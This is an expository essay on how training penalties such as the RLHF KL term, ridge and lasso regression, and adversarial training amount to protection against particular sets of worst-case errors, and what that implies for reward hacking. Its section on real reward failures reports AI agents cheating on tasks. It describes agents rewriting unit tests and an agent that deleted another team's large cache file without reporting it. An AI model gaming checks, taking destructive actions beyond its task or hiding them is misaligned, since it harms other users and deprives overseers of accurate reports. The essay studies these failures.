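# What alignment regularizers assume about reward errors

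## What is a regularizer, and how can it contain an assumption about errors?

A regularizer is a term that engineers add to a training objective to penalize some property of the solution other than its score. Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters to make a score as high as possible, but maximizing the score alone often gives poor results. For example, a regression curve may bend to pass through every stray data point, or a chatbot may pad its answers because raters tend to prefer long ones. To discourage such solutions, regularizers in regression often penalize large coefficients, and those in language-model training usually penalize distance from the model that training started with.

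For many regularizers, maximizing the score minus the penalty gives the same answer as maximizing the score while assuming it contains the worst error from a particular set. Anyone who uses such a penalty is in effect preparing for the errors in that set, even if they weren't thinking about errors. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because its methods maximize scores that contain errors, and capable models find them.

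### True reward and proxy reward

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are responses, so π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of response *y* to prompt *x*. Each response receives a reward, which is a single number, and training makes responses with high rewards more probable.

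Ideally that number would be the *true reward*, the score that would measure what the designers want. Nobody has access to it during training. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some of the usual substitutes: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, passed unit tests for working code. Whatever score training actually uses is the *proxy reward*. The *reward error* of a response is the proxy reward minus the true reward,

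$$e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r^{*}(x,y),$$

so a positive error means that the proxy overrates the response. (The literature has no fixed sign convention; Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtract the other way round.) *Reward misspecification* is the condition in which the two rewards differ. An error of the same size on every response to a prompt does no harm, since training only compares responses with one another. The damage comes from errors that favor some responses over others.

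*Reward hacking* is training that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or stalls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how optimization amplifies slight differences between the stated goal and the real one. A proxy may track the true reward closely over the responses a model ordinarily gives and still be a bad thing to maximize, because maximizing it means searching for the highest-scoring responses, which are more likely than others to be overrated.

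### How a language model is trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in detail. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, and fit a *reward model* to them, a second network that returns a score for any response. The usual assumption, which goes by the name Bradley–Terry, is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

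$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time. In the last step, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs tests on the code the model wrote. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that this method is still open to reward hacking, because a check of the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. People often assume the method is safe because tone doesn't affect the result of the check.

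Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective, requiring regularization". The standard regularizer is a penalty on the KL divergence from a *reference policy*, usually the instruction-following model from the first step. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

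The first term is the expected proxy reward. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the trained policy gives, of log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy gives more responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If training raises the probability of a response from 1% to 50%, the log ratio is log 50, or about 3.9. With β = 0.1, the penalty then subtracts about 0.39 points of reward each time the policy gives that response. In practice, engineers often compute the log ratio and apply the penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word), but add the reward only at the end of the response.

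The number β is the *penalty weight*. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, it sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the reference policy, so a larger β means a stronger penalty. The same paper traces the objective to 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues, who called it conservative fine-tuning. The textbook reason for the penalty is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This reason is sensible, but it doesn't specify which mistakes the penalty prevents.

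### Preparing for the worst case

*Robust optimization* means choosing the solution whose worst result over a stated set of errors is best. A driver with a train to catch can serve as an example. Route A takes 20 minutes of driving and has ten traffic lights; Route B takes 26 minutes and has two. If every light is green, A is faster by six minutes. A cautious driver supposes that each light may cost anything up to one minute, works out the worst case for each route (30 minutes for A, 28 for B) and takes B. In symbols, the driver solves

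$$\min_{\text{route}}\;\max_{\text{delays}\,\in\,U}\;\big(\text{driving time}+\text{delays}\big),$$

where *U* is the *uncertainty set*, the set of errors from which an imagined adversary may choose.

Another driver dislikes traffic lights and counts each one as an extra minute, without considering worst cases. This driver minimizes driving time plus one minute per light, which is a penalized objective with a penalty weight of one. The two drivers will take the same route on every map, because the worst-case delay on a route with *n* lights is exactly *n* minutes. The second driver's dislike therefore protects against delays of up to a minute at each light, even if they occur at every light on the route. The set does not include a flooded road or a light that stays red for fifteen minutes.

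In computer security, a *threat model* is a statement of which attacks to expect and how large they may be. If, for every policy, the penalized score in training equals the worst score over some uncertainty set, up to a constant, then that set can serve as the penalty's threat model. The weight β usually determines the size of the errors in the set, and the form of the penalty determines their shape.

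For rewards, a small calculation shows how much the shape matters. Take one prompt with a finite list of possible responses, and let an adversary remove a total of δ points of reward, divided among the responses in any way. Removing the points from response *i* lowers the expected reward by δ times the probability of *i*, so the adversary does best to spend everything on the most probable response. The worst case is

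$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\delta\,\max_i \pi_i ,$$

which is the ordinary objective with a penalty on the largest probability. With two responses that score 1.0 and 0.8 and an adversary who has half a point to spend, a policy that always gives the first response can fall to 0.5, while an even split keeps at least 0.65. Robustness here means hedging. Now give the adversary more power, and allow a deduction of up to δ from every response separately. Every policy then loses exactly δ, the ranking of policies stays as it was, and the best choice is the one that trusts the proxy completely. The larger uncertainty set gives no protection at all.

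Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study sets of this family, in which the learned rewards may shift by a limited total distance. They start from *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), the version of robust optimization in which the adversary changes a probability distribution instead of a single value, and prove that for this problem only the shift in average reward matters. Their experiments suggest that the value of preparing for the worst case depends on how that case is defined. On a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the true reward, standard DRO peaked at 0.79, below the 1.20 of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A variant that minimizes the worst-case *regret*, meaning the shortfall from the best policy under the same errors, reached 1.43.

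### Equality, approximation and analogy

Writers who say that a penalty "amounts to" robustness may mean any of several things, and they do not always say which.

In the traffic-light example, the penalty equals the worst case for every route, so it protects against a definite set of errors, and anyone can check whether a given error is in that set. The KL penalty also has an exact worst-case counterpart. A penalty that only approximates the worst case gives a weaker guarantee. If a delay at one light makes the driver miss the green at the next, delays compound, and adding a minute per light gives nearly the right answer when delays are short but a badly wrong one when they are long. An approximate result like this supports conclusions only about small errors, which is a serious limit where a successful hack can turn a failing response into one with full marks.

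The link between a penalty and an assumption about errors is only an analogy when the penalty discourages something that seems risky, but nobody has found an uncertainty set for which it gives the worst case, exactly or approximately. Such a penalty may still help, but the evidence has to come from experiments because no theorem establishes which errors it covers.

### How real rewards fail

Knowing a penalty's threat model is useful only alongside some knowledge of the errors that rewards contain. The main kinds are these:

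- *Random noise.* A score may be too high or too low by chance, and selecting the highest scores then selects lucky responses along with good ones. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to drafting a basketball team on height alone, which leads to predictable disappointment even though height does go with ability.
- *Systematic bias.* Reward models pick up the leanings of the people who supplied the ratings. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe the two best-known results, longer answers without more content and agreement with whatever the user believes.
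- *Missing terms.* The proxy leaves out something that the designers care about, and training neglects it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists this under-investment in unmeasured quality as a distinct mechanism of reward hacking and notes that it requires no malicious agent.
- *Exploitable checks.* A response passes the check without doing the task, or, in the words of Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, by "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". A coding agent that rewrites the unit tests is the standard example.
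- *Errors on unfamiliar responses.* A reward model may be accurate on responses like those in its training data and wildly wrong elsewhere, and optimization moves the policy elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant point out that weak optimization may give no warning of this at all.

A single hack can belong to more than one of these kinds of error, but the kinds differ a good deal in size and in how many responses they affect. A bias toward length adds a little reward to very many responses, while a rewritten test adds the whole reward to a response that the reference policy might almost never have given. Noise doesn't systematically raise or lower rewards, but selecting for high reward favors the responses whose rewards it happened to raise. An uncertainty set that describes one of these errors well may describe another badly. Experiments have established the overall consequence, which is that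 proxy reward can keep rising after the true reward, or a stand-in for it, has begun to fall.

Reward hacking remains common in the newest systems. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. The lowest rate is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the best models means little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache.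 It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The goal measured free space but had no term for the other team's work.

Other tests also show that the behavior is widespread. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's example to copy (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*).

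These figures describe finished models, so we can't tell from a cheating rate which error in which training reward produced the behavior, or what penalty was applied at the time. *EvalSafetyGap* gives a comparison more closely tied to training. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive because it covers only one family of models. Still, the result fits the usual explanation that the policy finds errors in its reward because training reinforces exploiting them. A regularizer is supposed to remove the incentive to exploit some of those errors. For each regularizer, we therefore need to ask which errors it covers and whether those are the errors that occur.

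## When does a penalty in regression equal protection against the worst errors in the data?

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, from a weighted sum of measured features, such as floor area and distance from the nearest station. The data form a matrix *X*, with a row for each house and a column for each feature, and a list *y* of known prices. Fitting the model means choosing coefficients *w* that make the residual *r* = *y* − *Xw* small. The usual measure of its size is the 2-norm ‖*r*‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A penalized score adds λ times a norm of the coefficients to this, and the two most common penalties are ridge and lasso. For each of them, there is a set of errors in *X* for which the largest possible residual norm exactly equals the penalized score, provided that neither term is squared. The proofs take a few lines and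 also show when the equality fails.

### A limit on the total error

Suppose that some measurements are wrong and the correct matrix is *X* + Δ. An imagined adversary may pick any Δ whose *Frobenius norm* is at most λ. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries, so it limits the total error but not where the error goes. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimized the worst-case residual for data that are unknown but bounded. They found that the method amounts to Tikhonov regularization, the general name for penalizing the 2-norm of the solution. In the simplest version, where only *X* may change, the result is

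$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F\le\lambda}\;\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2\;=\;\|y-Xw\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_2 .$$

The adversary turns the residual *r* into *r* − Δ*w*. By the triangle inequality, the new residual is no longer than ‖*r*‖₂ + ‖Δ*w*‖₂. Each entry of Δ*w* is the product of one row of Δ with *w*, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps it at the 2-norm of that row times ‖*w*‖₂. Squaring these caps and adding them over the rows gives ‖Δ*w*‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F ‖*w*‖₂ ≤ λ‖*w*‖₂. The adversary therefore cannot exceed the right-hand side, but can reach it with

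$$\Delta^{\star}=-\lambda\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_2}\,\frac{w^{\top}}{\|w\|_2}.$$

This matrix is λ times the product of a unit column vector and a unit row vector, so its Frobenius norm is λ. Multiplied by *w*, it gives a vector of length λ‖*w*‖₂ that points directly against *r*. Subtracting that vector from *r* lengthens the residual by λ‖*w*‖₂ without changing its direction. (If the fit is perfect, *r* is zero and any unit vector can replace *r*/‖*r*‖₂.) The worst error therefore enlarges every nonzero residual, and most of it falls on the features with the largest coefficients, where a given mismeasurement changes the predictions most.

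### A limit on each column

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave the adversary a different limit. Each column of Δ, which holds the errors in one feature, may have a 2-norm of up to λ, whatever happens in the other columns. The worst case becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le\lambda\ \text{for every}\ j}\;\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2\;=\;\|y-Xw\|_2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j| ,$$

where δ_j is column *j* of Δ. The sum on the right is the 1-norm of the coefficients, which is the lasso's penalty. The proof has the same two halves. Since Δ*w* is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its coefficient, its length is at most λ times the 1-norm. The adversary reaches that length by setting every column to −λ sign(*w*_j) *r*/‖*r*‖₂, so that all the columns damage the fit in the same direction. If the limits differ from feature to feature, each coefficient gets its own weight.

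For a fit with a residual norm of 5, coefficients (3, 4) and λ = 0.1, the worst-case residual norm under the Frobenius limit is 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5, because the coefficients have a 2-norm of 5. Their 1-norm is 7, so the worst case under the column limit is 5.7. Under the Frobenius limit, the adversary puts an error of length 0.06 in the first column and 0.08 in the second, which add 0.18 and 0.32 to the residual norm. Under the column limit, both columns get an error of length 0.1, which adds 0.3 and 0.4. If the coefficients were (5, 0), both limits would give 5.5. Spreading the same 2-norm over several features therefore raises the worst case only under the column limit.

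The Frobenius limit suits someone who thinks the table contains a certain total amount of error but doesn't know where it is. The column limit suits a table in which each feature comes from its own instrument or processing step, and every feature may be wrong at once. Xu and colleagues recommend the column limit when noisy preprocessing produces the features and the analyst knows how large the noise can be. They would set each column's limit so that the error exceeds it only with a small, chosen probability. For 100 houses and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry, a typical column error has length 0.1, so λ should be somewhat above 0.1.

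Neither penalty protects against errors in the prices. If the adversary can also shift the prices *y* by any vector of length up to ε, the worst case rises by exactly ε for every choice of coefficients, so the best fit doesn't change.

The column limit also explains why the lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Xu and colleagues prove that a feature gets no weight if some permitted change to its column would make it irrelevant. With a single feature, if the part of its column that points along *y* is shorter than λ, the adversary can remove that part. The feature then has no linear relation to price, so its best coefficient is zero. With many features, the adversary can do this to every weak one separately. Under the Frobenius limit, the changes to all columns share one limit, and ridge shrinks coefficients, usually without setting any to zero. Outside regression, support vector machines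 (a type of classifier) with a norm penalty also solve an unpenalized robust problem, according to the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010).

### Dual norms

Both penalties come out of a single calculation. The adversary chooses the length *c*_j of the error in each column and gains the sum of *c*_j|*w*_j|. The largest gain available under a limit on some norm of the list *c* defines the *dual norm* of *w*:

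$$\|w\|_{*}=\max_{\|c\|\le 1}\;\sum_j c_j w_j .$$

The 2-norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm is dual to the ∞-norm, the largest entry in absolute value. Xu and colleagues prove the rule for any symmetric norm, so a statistician who starts from such a penalty can find its error limit by taking the dual.

| Limit on the column errors | Penalty | Worst case for residual norm 5, coefficients (3, 4), λ = 0.1 |
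|---|---|---|
| Root of the summed squares at most λ | λ times the 2-norm | 5.5 |
| Each at most λ | λ times the 1-norm | 5.7 |
| Sum at most λ | λ times the largest coefficient | 5.4 |

The two limits on reward deductions in the previous section follow the same rule. Limiting the sum of the deductions amounts to penalizing the largest probability, while limiting each deduction separately amounts to penalizing the sum of the probabilities, which is always one.

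### Different sets, same penalty

*Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) proves more generally that every norm penalty corresponds to an uncertainty set. Let *g* be a norm that measures the misfit and *h* any norm of the coefficients. If the adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies *g*(Δ*w*) ≤ λ*h*(*w*) for every *w*, then the worst case is exactly *g*(*r*) + λ*h*(*w*).

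Using the penalty to define the set looks circular. Bertsimas and Copenhaver raise this objection and answer it for the lasso. They start from the number of nonzero coefficients, which the lasso's penalty usually stands in for, and allow any Δ that causes a misfit of at most λ times that number for every *w* of norm at most one. The resulting set is identical to the one with a limit on each column. For an arbitrary *h* the circularity remains, and judging whether the set is plausible requires knowing how the measurements go wrong.

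For the 2-norm, the general theorem gives a larger set than the Frobenius limit. It contains every matrix that stretches no vector by more than a factor of λ. For λ = 0.1, this includes a matrix with 0.1 in the first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, although its Frobenius norm is 0.14. With 100 features and at least as many houses, the Frobenius norm can reach ten times λ. The penalty is still λ‖*w*‖₂ for both sets, because both contain the worst perturbation Δ* and no matrix in the larger set does more damage. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that a whole family of limits gives this penalty, including some stricter than the Frobenius one.

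Using the penalty does not determine which of these sets applies, and the same is true of penalties on language models. There is still a definite test of which errors a regression penalty covers. When the residual is zero, the worst case must equal λ*h*(*w*), so no set with this penalty can contain a Δ that does more damage than that. The set in the general theorem is therefore the largest possible.

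### The trouble with squares

Textbook ridge regression minimizes ‖*r*‖₂² + μ‖*w*‖₂², with both terms squared. It is a common slip to call this the worst case over perturbations of size μ. Squaring the actual worst case gives

$$\big(\|r\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_2\big)^2=\|r\|_2^2+2\lambda\|r\|_2\|w\|_2+\lambda^2\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

and the textbook objective has no counterpart to the middle term. In the example the squared worst case is 30.25, while the textbook objective with μ = 0.1 is 27.5. Bertsimas and Copenhaver acknowledge the difference in a footnote, where they follow "the usual convention and overlook this technicality". They add that equivalence results for the squared loss exist but need more complicated uncertainty sets.

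For a single list of prices, the two versions do give the same family of solutions as the weights vary. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$X^{\top}r=\lambda\,\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|w\|_2}\,w\quad\text{(unsquared)},\qquad X^{\top}r=\mu\,w\quad\text{(textbook)},$$

so the same coefficients solve both problems when μ = λ‖*r*‖₂/‖*w*‖₂, with the norms taken at the solution. For the lasso, whose textbook form squares only the residual, the conversion is μ = 2λ‖*r*‖₂. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the equivalence of the two lasso forms as a theorem and credits it to Xu and colleagues. A statistician who tunes the weight by trial on held-out data can use either form.

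The slip matters when someone reads the weight as the size of the errors. If a textbook ridge fit with μ = 0.1 has a residual norm of 5 and a coefficient norm of 5, the implied λ is also 0.1. If the prices are ten times as noisy, so that the residual norm is 50 and the coefficients stay about the same, the implied λ falls to 0.01, and the same textbook weight covers measurement errors only a tenth as large. *Sharp Oracle Inequalities for Square Root Regularization* (2015) describes the conversion for the lasso as scaling by an estimate of the noise level. The main attraction of the unsquared lasso is that, unlike the textbook version, it doesn't require knowing the noise level to choose a good weight.

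The two scales also differ at the upper end, because the implied λ approaches a finite value, ‖*X*ᵀ*y*‖₂/‖*y*‖₂, as μ grows without limit. An adversary allowed that much error can erase the relation between all the features and the prices at once, so the best response is to set every coefficient to zero. In textbook ridge, the coefficients approach zero but don't reach it.

The correspondence also fails for some regression problems. *New insights for the multivariate square-root lasso* (2019) points out that the unsquared and squared lasso generally have different families of solutions when a model predicts several quantities jointly. The unsquared version there measures misfit with a norm other than the square root of the usual sum of squares.

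### An average instead of a worst case

Textbook ridge has an exact interpretation of its own, though it involves no adversary. Bertsimas and Ma (2024), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, replaced the worst perturbation with an average over all perturbations in the set, equally weighted. For any one of them,

$$\|r-\Delta w\|_2^2=\|r\|_2^2-2\,r^{\top}\Delta w+\|\Delta w\|_2^2 .$$

If the set contains −Δ whenever it contains Δ, the middle term cancels in the average. Suppose that each entry of *X* may be off by up to ρ in either direction. An error spread evenly over that range has a mean square of ρ²/3. With *m* houses, the average is then

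$$\|r\|_2^2+\frac{m\rho^2}{3}\,\|w\|_2^2 ,$$

which is textbook ridge with μ = *m*ρ²/3. Bertsimas and Ma obtain the same form, with other weights, for several other symmetric sets. In fact any uncorrelated errors with mean zero and the same variance would give the same penalty, so the shape of the set hardly matters here.

Guarding against average errors requires far less protection than guarding against the worst case, because random errors mostly cancel while an adversary can make them add up. With 100 houses, each with a residual of 0.5, ρ = 0.03 and the coefficients (3, 4), μ is 0.03. The squared residual norm, averaged over the random errors, rises from 25 to 25.75, which corresponds to a norm of about 5.07. An adversary limited to errors of the same size could move every prediction by 0.03 × 7 = 0.21, raising every residual to 0.71 and the norm from 5 to 7.1.

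Bertsimas and Ma also show that the equality fails for sets that are not symmetric. If the tape that measured the floors always reads long, the middle term does not cancel. Shrinking the coefficients is then the wrong remedy, because the average error needs to be corrected in the data. On this reading, textbook ridge deals with noise but does not correct consistent bias.

Bertsimas and Ma compared the averaged and worst-case forms on ten public datasets with artificial errors added. The averaged form's squared error on held-out data was 0.4% to 0.9% lower on average. This is weak evidence for averaging itself. Both forms have the same family of solutions, so most of the gap must come from how the experiments chose the weights.

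### When a penalty only bounds the worst case

Perhaps the most natural assumption about a table of measurements is that every entry may be off by up to a fixed amount. Averaging over these errors gives textbook ridge regression, but minimizing the worst-case loss, measured with the 2-norm, is not equivalent to adding any penalty on the coefficients.

In the earlier example of 100 houses, with each entry off by at most 0.03 and coefficients (3, 4), the adversary can add 0.21 to the size of every residual. If the residuals are all 0.5, their norm rises from 5 to 7.1. If one house has a residual of 5 and the model fits the other 99 perfectly, the norm also starts at 5 but rises only to 5.61. A penalty that depends only on the coefficients is the same in both cases, so it cannot equal both increases, 2.1 and 0.61.

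Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that some penalty always bounds the worst case from above, whatever the set. Here the bounds are

$$\|r\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_1\;\le\;\text{worst case}\;\le\;\|r\|_2+\sqrt{m}\,\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

For the 100 houses, the lower bound adds a penalty of 0.21 and the upper bound adds 2.1. Minimizing the upper bound is safe but may be far too cautious. The gap between the two penalties grows with the number of houses, reaching a factor of 100 with 10,000 houses.

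The triangle inequality explains what goes wrong. In the 2-norm, two lengths add up fully only if the vectors point the same way, so equality requires an adversary who can aim all the damage along the residual, whatever the residual happens to be. The Frobenius and column limits permit this. A separate limit on every entry caps the damage to each prediction, and the adversary does best by hitting all the predictions equally hard. The requirement is weaker for two other measures of misfit. If the measure is the sum of absolute residuals, the damage need only match the residuals in sign. If the measure is the largest residual, hitting that one is enough. Bertsimas and Copenhaver work out the conditions for misfit in any *p*-norm (the *p*-th root of the sum of the *p*-th powers) and *m* of at least 2:

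| What the adversary's limit applies to | Penalty norm | Equality holds for |
|---|---|---|
| The damage *g*(Δ*w*), at most λ*h*(*w*) for every *w* | *h* | Every measure of misfit *g* that is a norm |
| The *q*-norm of all entries together | Dual of the *q*-norm | *p* = 1, *q* or ∞ |
| The *q*-norm of the singular values (the matrix's stretching factors) | 2-norm | *p* = 1, 2 or ∞ |
| The *q*-norm of each row separately | Dual of the *q*-norm | *p* = 1 or ∞ |

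In some rows, the weight also includes a factor that depends on *m*. Setting *q* = 2 in the second row gives the Frobenius limit, and setting *q* = ∞ gives the separate limit on every entry.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver state that, where equality fails, the robust and penalized problems may share no solution at any weight. Their one-feature example does not support this. They give the robust coefficient as 0.6 for every λ, but it works out to (3 − λ)/(5 + λ²), which falls from 0.6 to zero as λ rises to 3, and the penalized coefficient covers the same range. The bounds on the worst case do not depend on this example.

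The last row of the table is closest to current machine learning. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that robust regression with a limit on the error in each row of the data is equivalent to adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an adversary has altered one at a time. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) places that method and the unsquared lasso at opposite ends of one family of Wasserstein sets, which limit how far the distribution of the data may move. So the exact equality between penalty and protection does not hold for adversarial training with the usual squared misfit, even when the model is linear.

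## Does the equality survive in neural networks?

In neural networks, the equality mostly holds only as an approximation. The penalty that corresponds to adversarial training is accurate when the adversary's changes to the inputs are small and the loss (the number that training minimizes) is nearly linear over that range. Otherwise it can be far off. Exact results exist for linear models, and a linear classifier is the simplest example for seeing where the approximation comes in.

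### A linear classifier

A linear classifier assigns an input *x* to one of two classes, labeled +1 and −1, according to the sign of *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*. Its *margin* on an example with label *y* is *y*(*w*ᵀ*x* + *b*), which is positive when the answer is correct. An attacker who may change each coordinate of *x* by up to ε can take ε|*w*_j| off the margin through coordinate *j*. The attacker chooses the direction of every change separately, so the effects add up:

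$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;y\big(w^{\top}(x+\delta)+b\big)\;=\;y\big(w^{\top}x+b\big)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

With weights (2, −1), an example labeled +1 might have a margin of 1.5. If ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first coordinate by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. These changes reduce the margin by 0.2 and 0.1, to 1.2, so the answer is still correct. Any ε above 0.5 would make it wrong.

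Images have thousands of coordinates, so small changes to many of them can add up and remove a large margin. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to explain why slightly altered inputs fool classifiers. One of their linear classifiers misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s. When they changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%, although people can still read such images easily.

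Training usually minimizes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). Adversarial training puts the 1-norm inside this loss, while an ordinary 1-norm penalty stays outside:

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w^{\top}x+b)}\big)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w^{\top}x+b)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

(The paper prints the first formula with the label multiplying the norm as well, which is right only for the label +1.) With the weights above and ε = λ = 0.1, the two compare as follows:

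| Margin | Loss | Added by the attack | Added by the ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.062 | 0.3 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.298 | 0.3 |

The attack adds almost nothing to the loss where the classifier is right by a wide margin, but the ordinary penalty adds the maximum everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the penalty overestimates what an adversary can do, especially in deep networks. In their experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. A 1-norm penalty on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, kept the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

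### A penalty on the input gradient

A network has no single weight vector, but near any given input its loss is roughly linear. The *input gradient* ∇ₓ*L* lists how fast the loss rises as each input coordinate increases. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about ∇ₓ*L* · δ, and maximizing this over the permitted changes gives the dual norm again:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_{*} .$$

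If the limit applies to each coordinate, the penalty is the 1-norm of the gradient. The attack that achieves the linear maximum moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the *fast gradient sign method*, and it needs only one gradient calculation. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs is, to first order, the same as penalizing the gradient norm with weight ε/2. With the 2-norm, this is a penalty Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

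As in regression, random errors require much less protection than adversarially chosen ones. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of digits altered to fool it. Adversarial training cut this error rate to 17.9%, but training with random changes of the same size to each pixel only cut it to 86.2%.

We can check the approximation on the linear classifier. At a margin of 1.5, the 1-norm of its input gradient is 0.547. For ε = 0.1, the predicted increase in loss under attack is 0.055, and the actual increase is 0.062. For ε = 1, the predicted increase is 0.55, but the actual increase is 1.5. Because the classifier is linear, the whole discrepancy comes from the curvature of the logistic loss, whereas a neural network also adds its own curvature.

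One exact result applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) considers adversarial training that penalizes how far the attack moves the network's outputs. While the altered inputs stay in one region, this training is equivalent to penalizing the largest factor by which the network stretches a change in the input. The result therefore again holds only for small changes.

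### When a small gradient is misleading

Penalizing the gradient of the loss has a further weakness, because a network can reduce that gradient without becoming any harder to attack. Multiply *w* and *b* in the linear classifier by ten. Every input keeps its class, and exactly the same attacks succeed, but the margin rises from 1.5 to 15, where the logistic loss is almost flat. With ε = 0.6, which is enough to reverse the answer, the results are:

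| | Original weights | Weights ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Loss plus gradient penalty | 0.53 | 0.000006 |
| Loss under the worst attack | 0.85 | 3.05 |

The penalized loss falls nearly to zero while the real worst case becomes more than three times as bad. In a network, the flat stretch can also cause *gradient masking*, where attacks that follow the gradient for only a few steps fail but longer attacks still succeed. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, note that many published defenses relied on masking and failed against stronger attacks.

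Training can also destroy the linearity that the approximation needs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a network on small photographs altered by a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a pixel. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy against a multi-step attack dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy against the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. One step finds the worst change only if the gradient is constant over the permitted range, and the gradients at nearby points became misaligned just when robustness collapsed. Until then, the average loss under the multi-step attack had never been more than 5% above that under the one-step attack, so there was little warning. A penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned prevented the collapse.

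This looks a lot like reward hacking. Training used robustness to an attack that takes little compute as a proxy for robustness to the worst attack, and optimization produced a solution that resisted the first but not the second.

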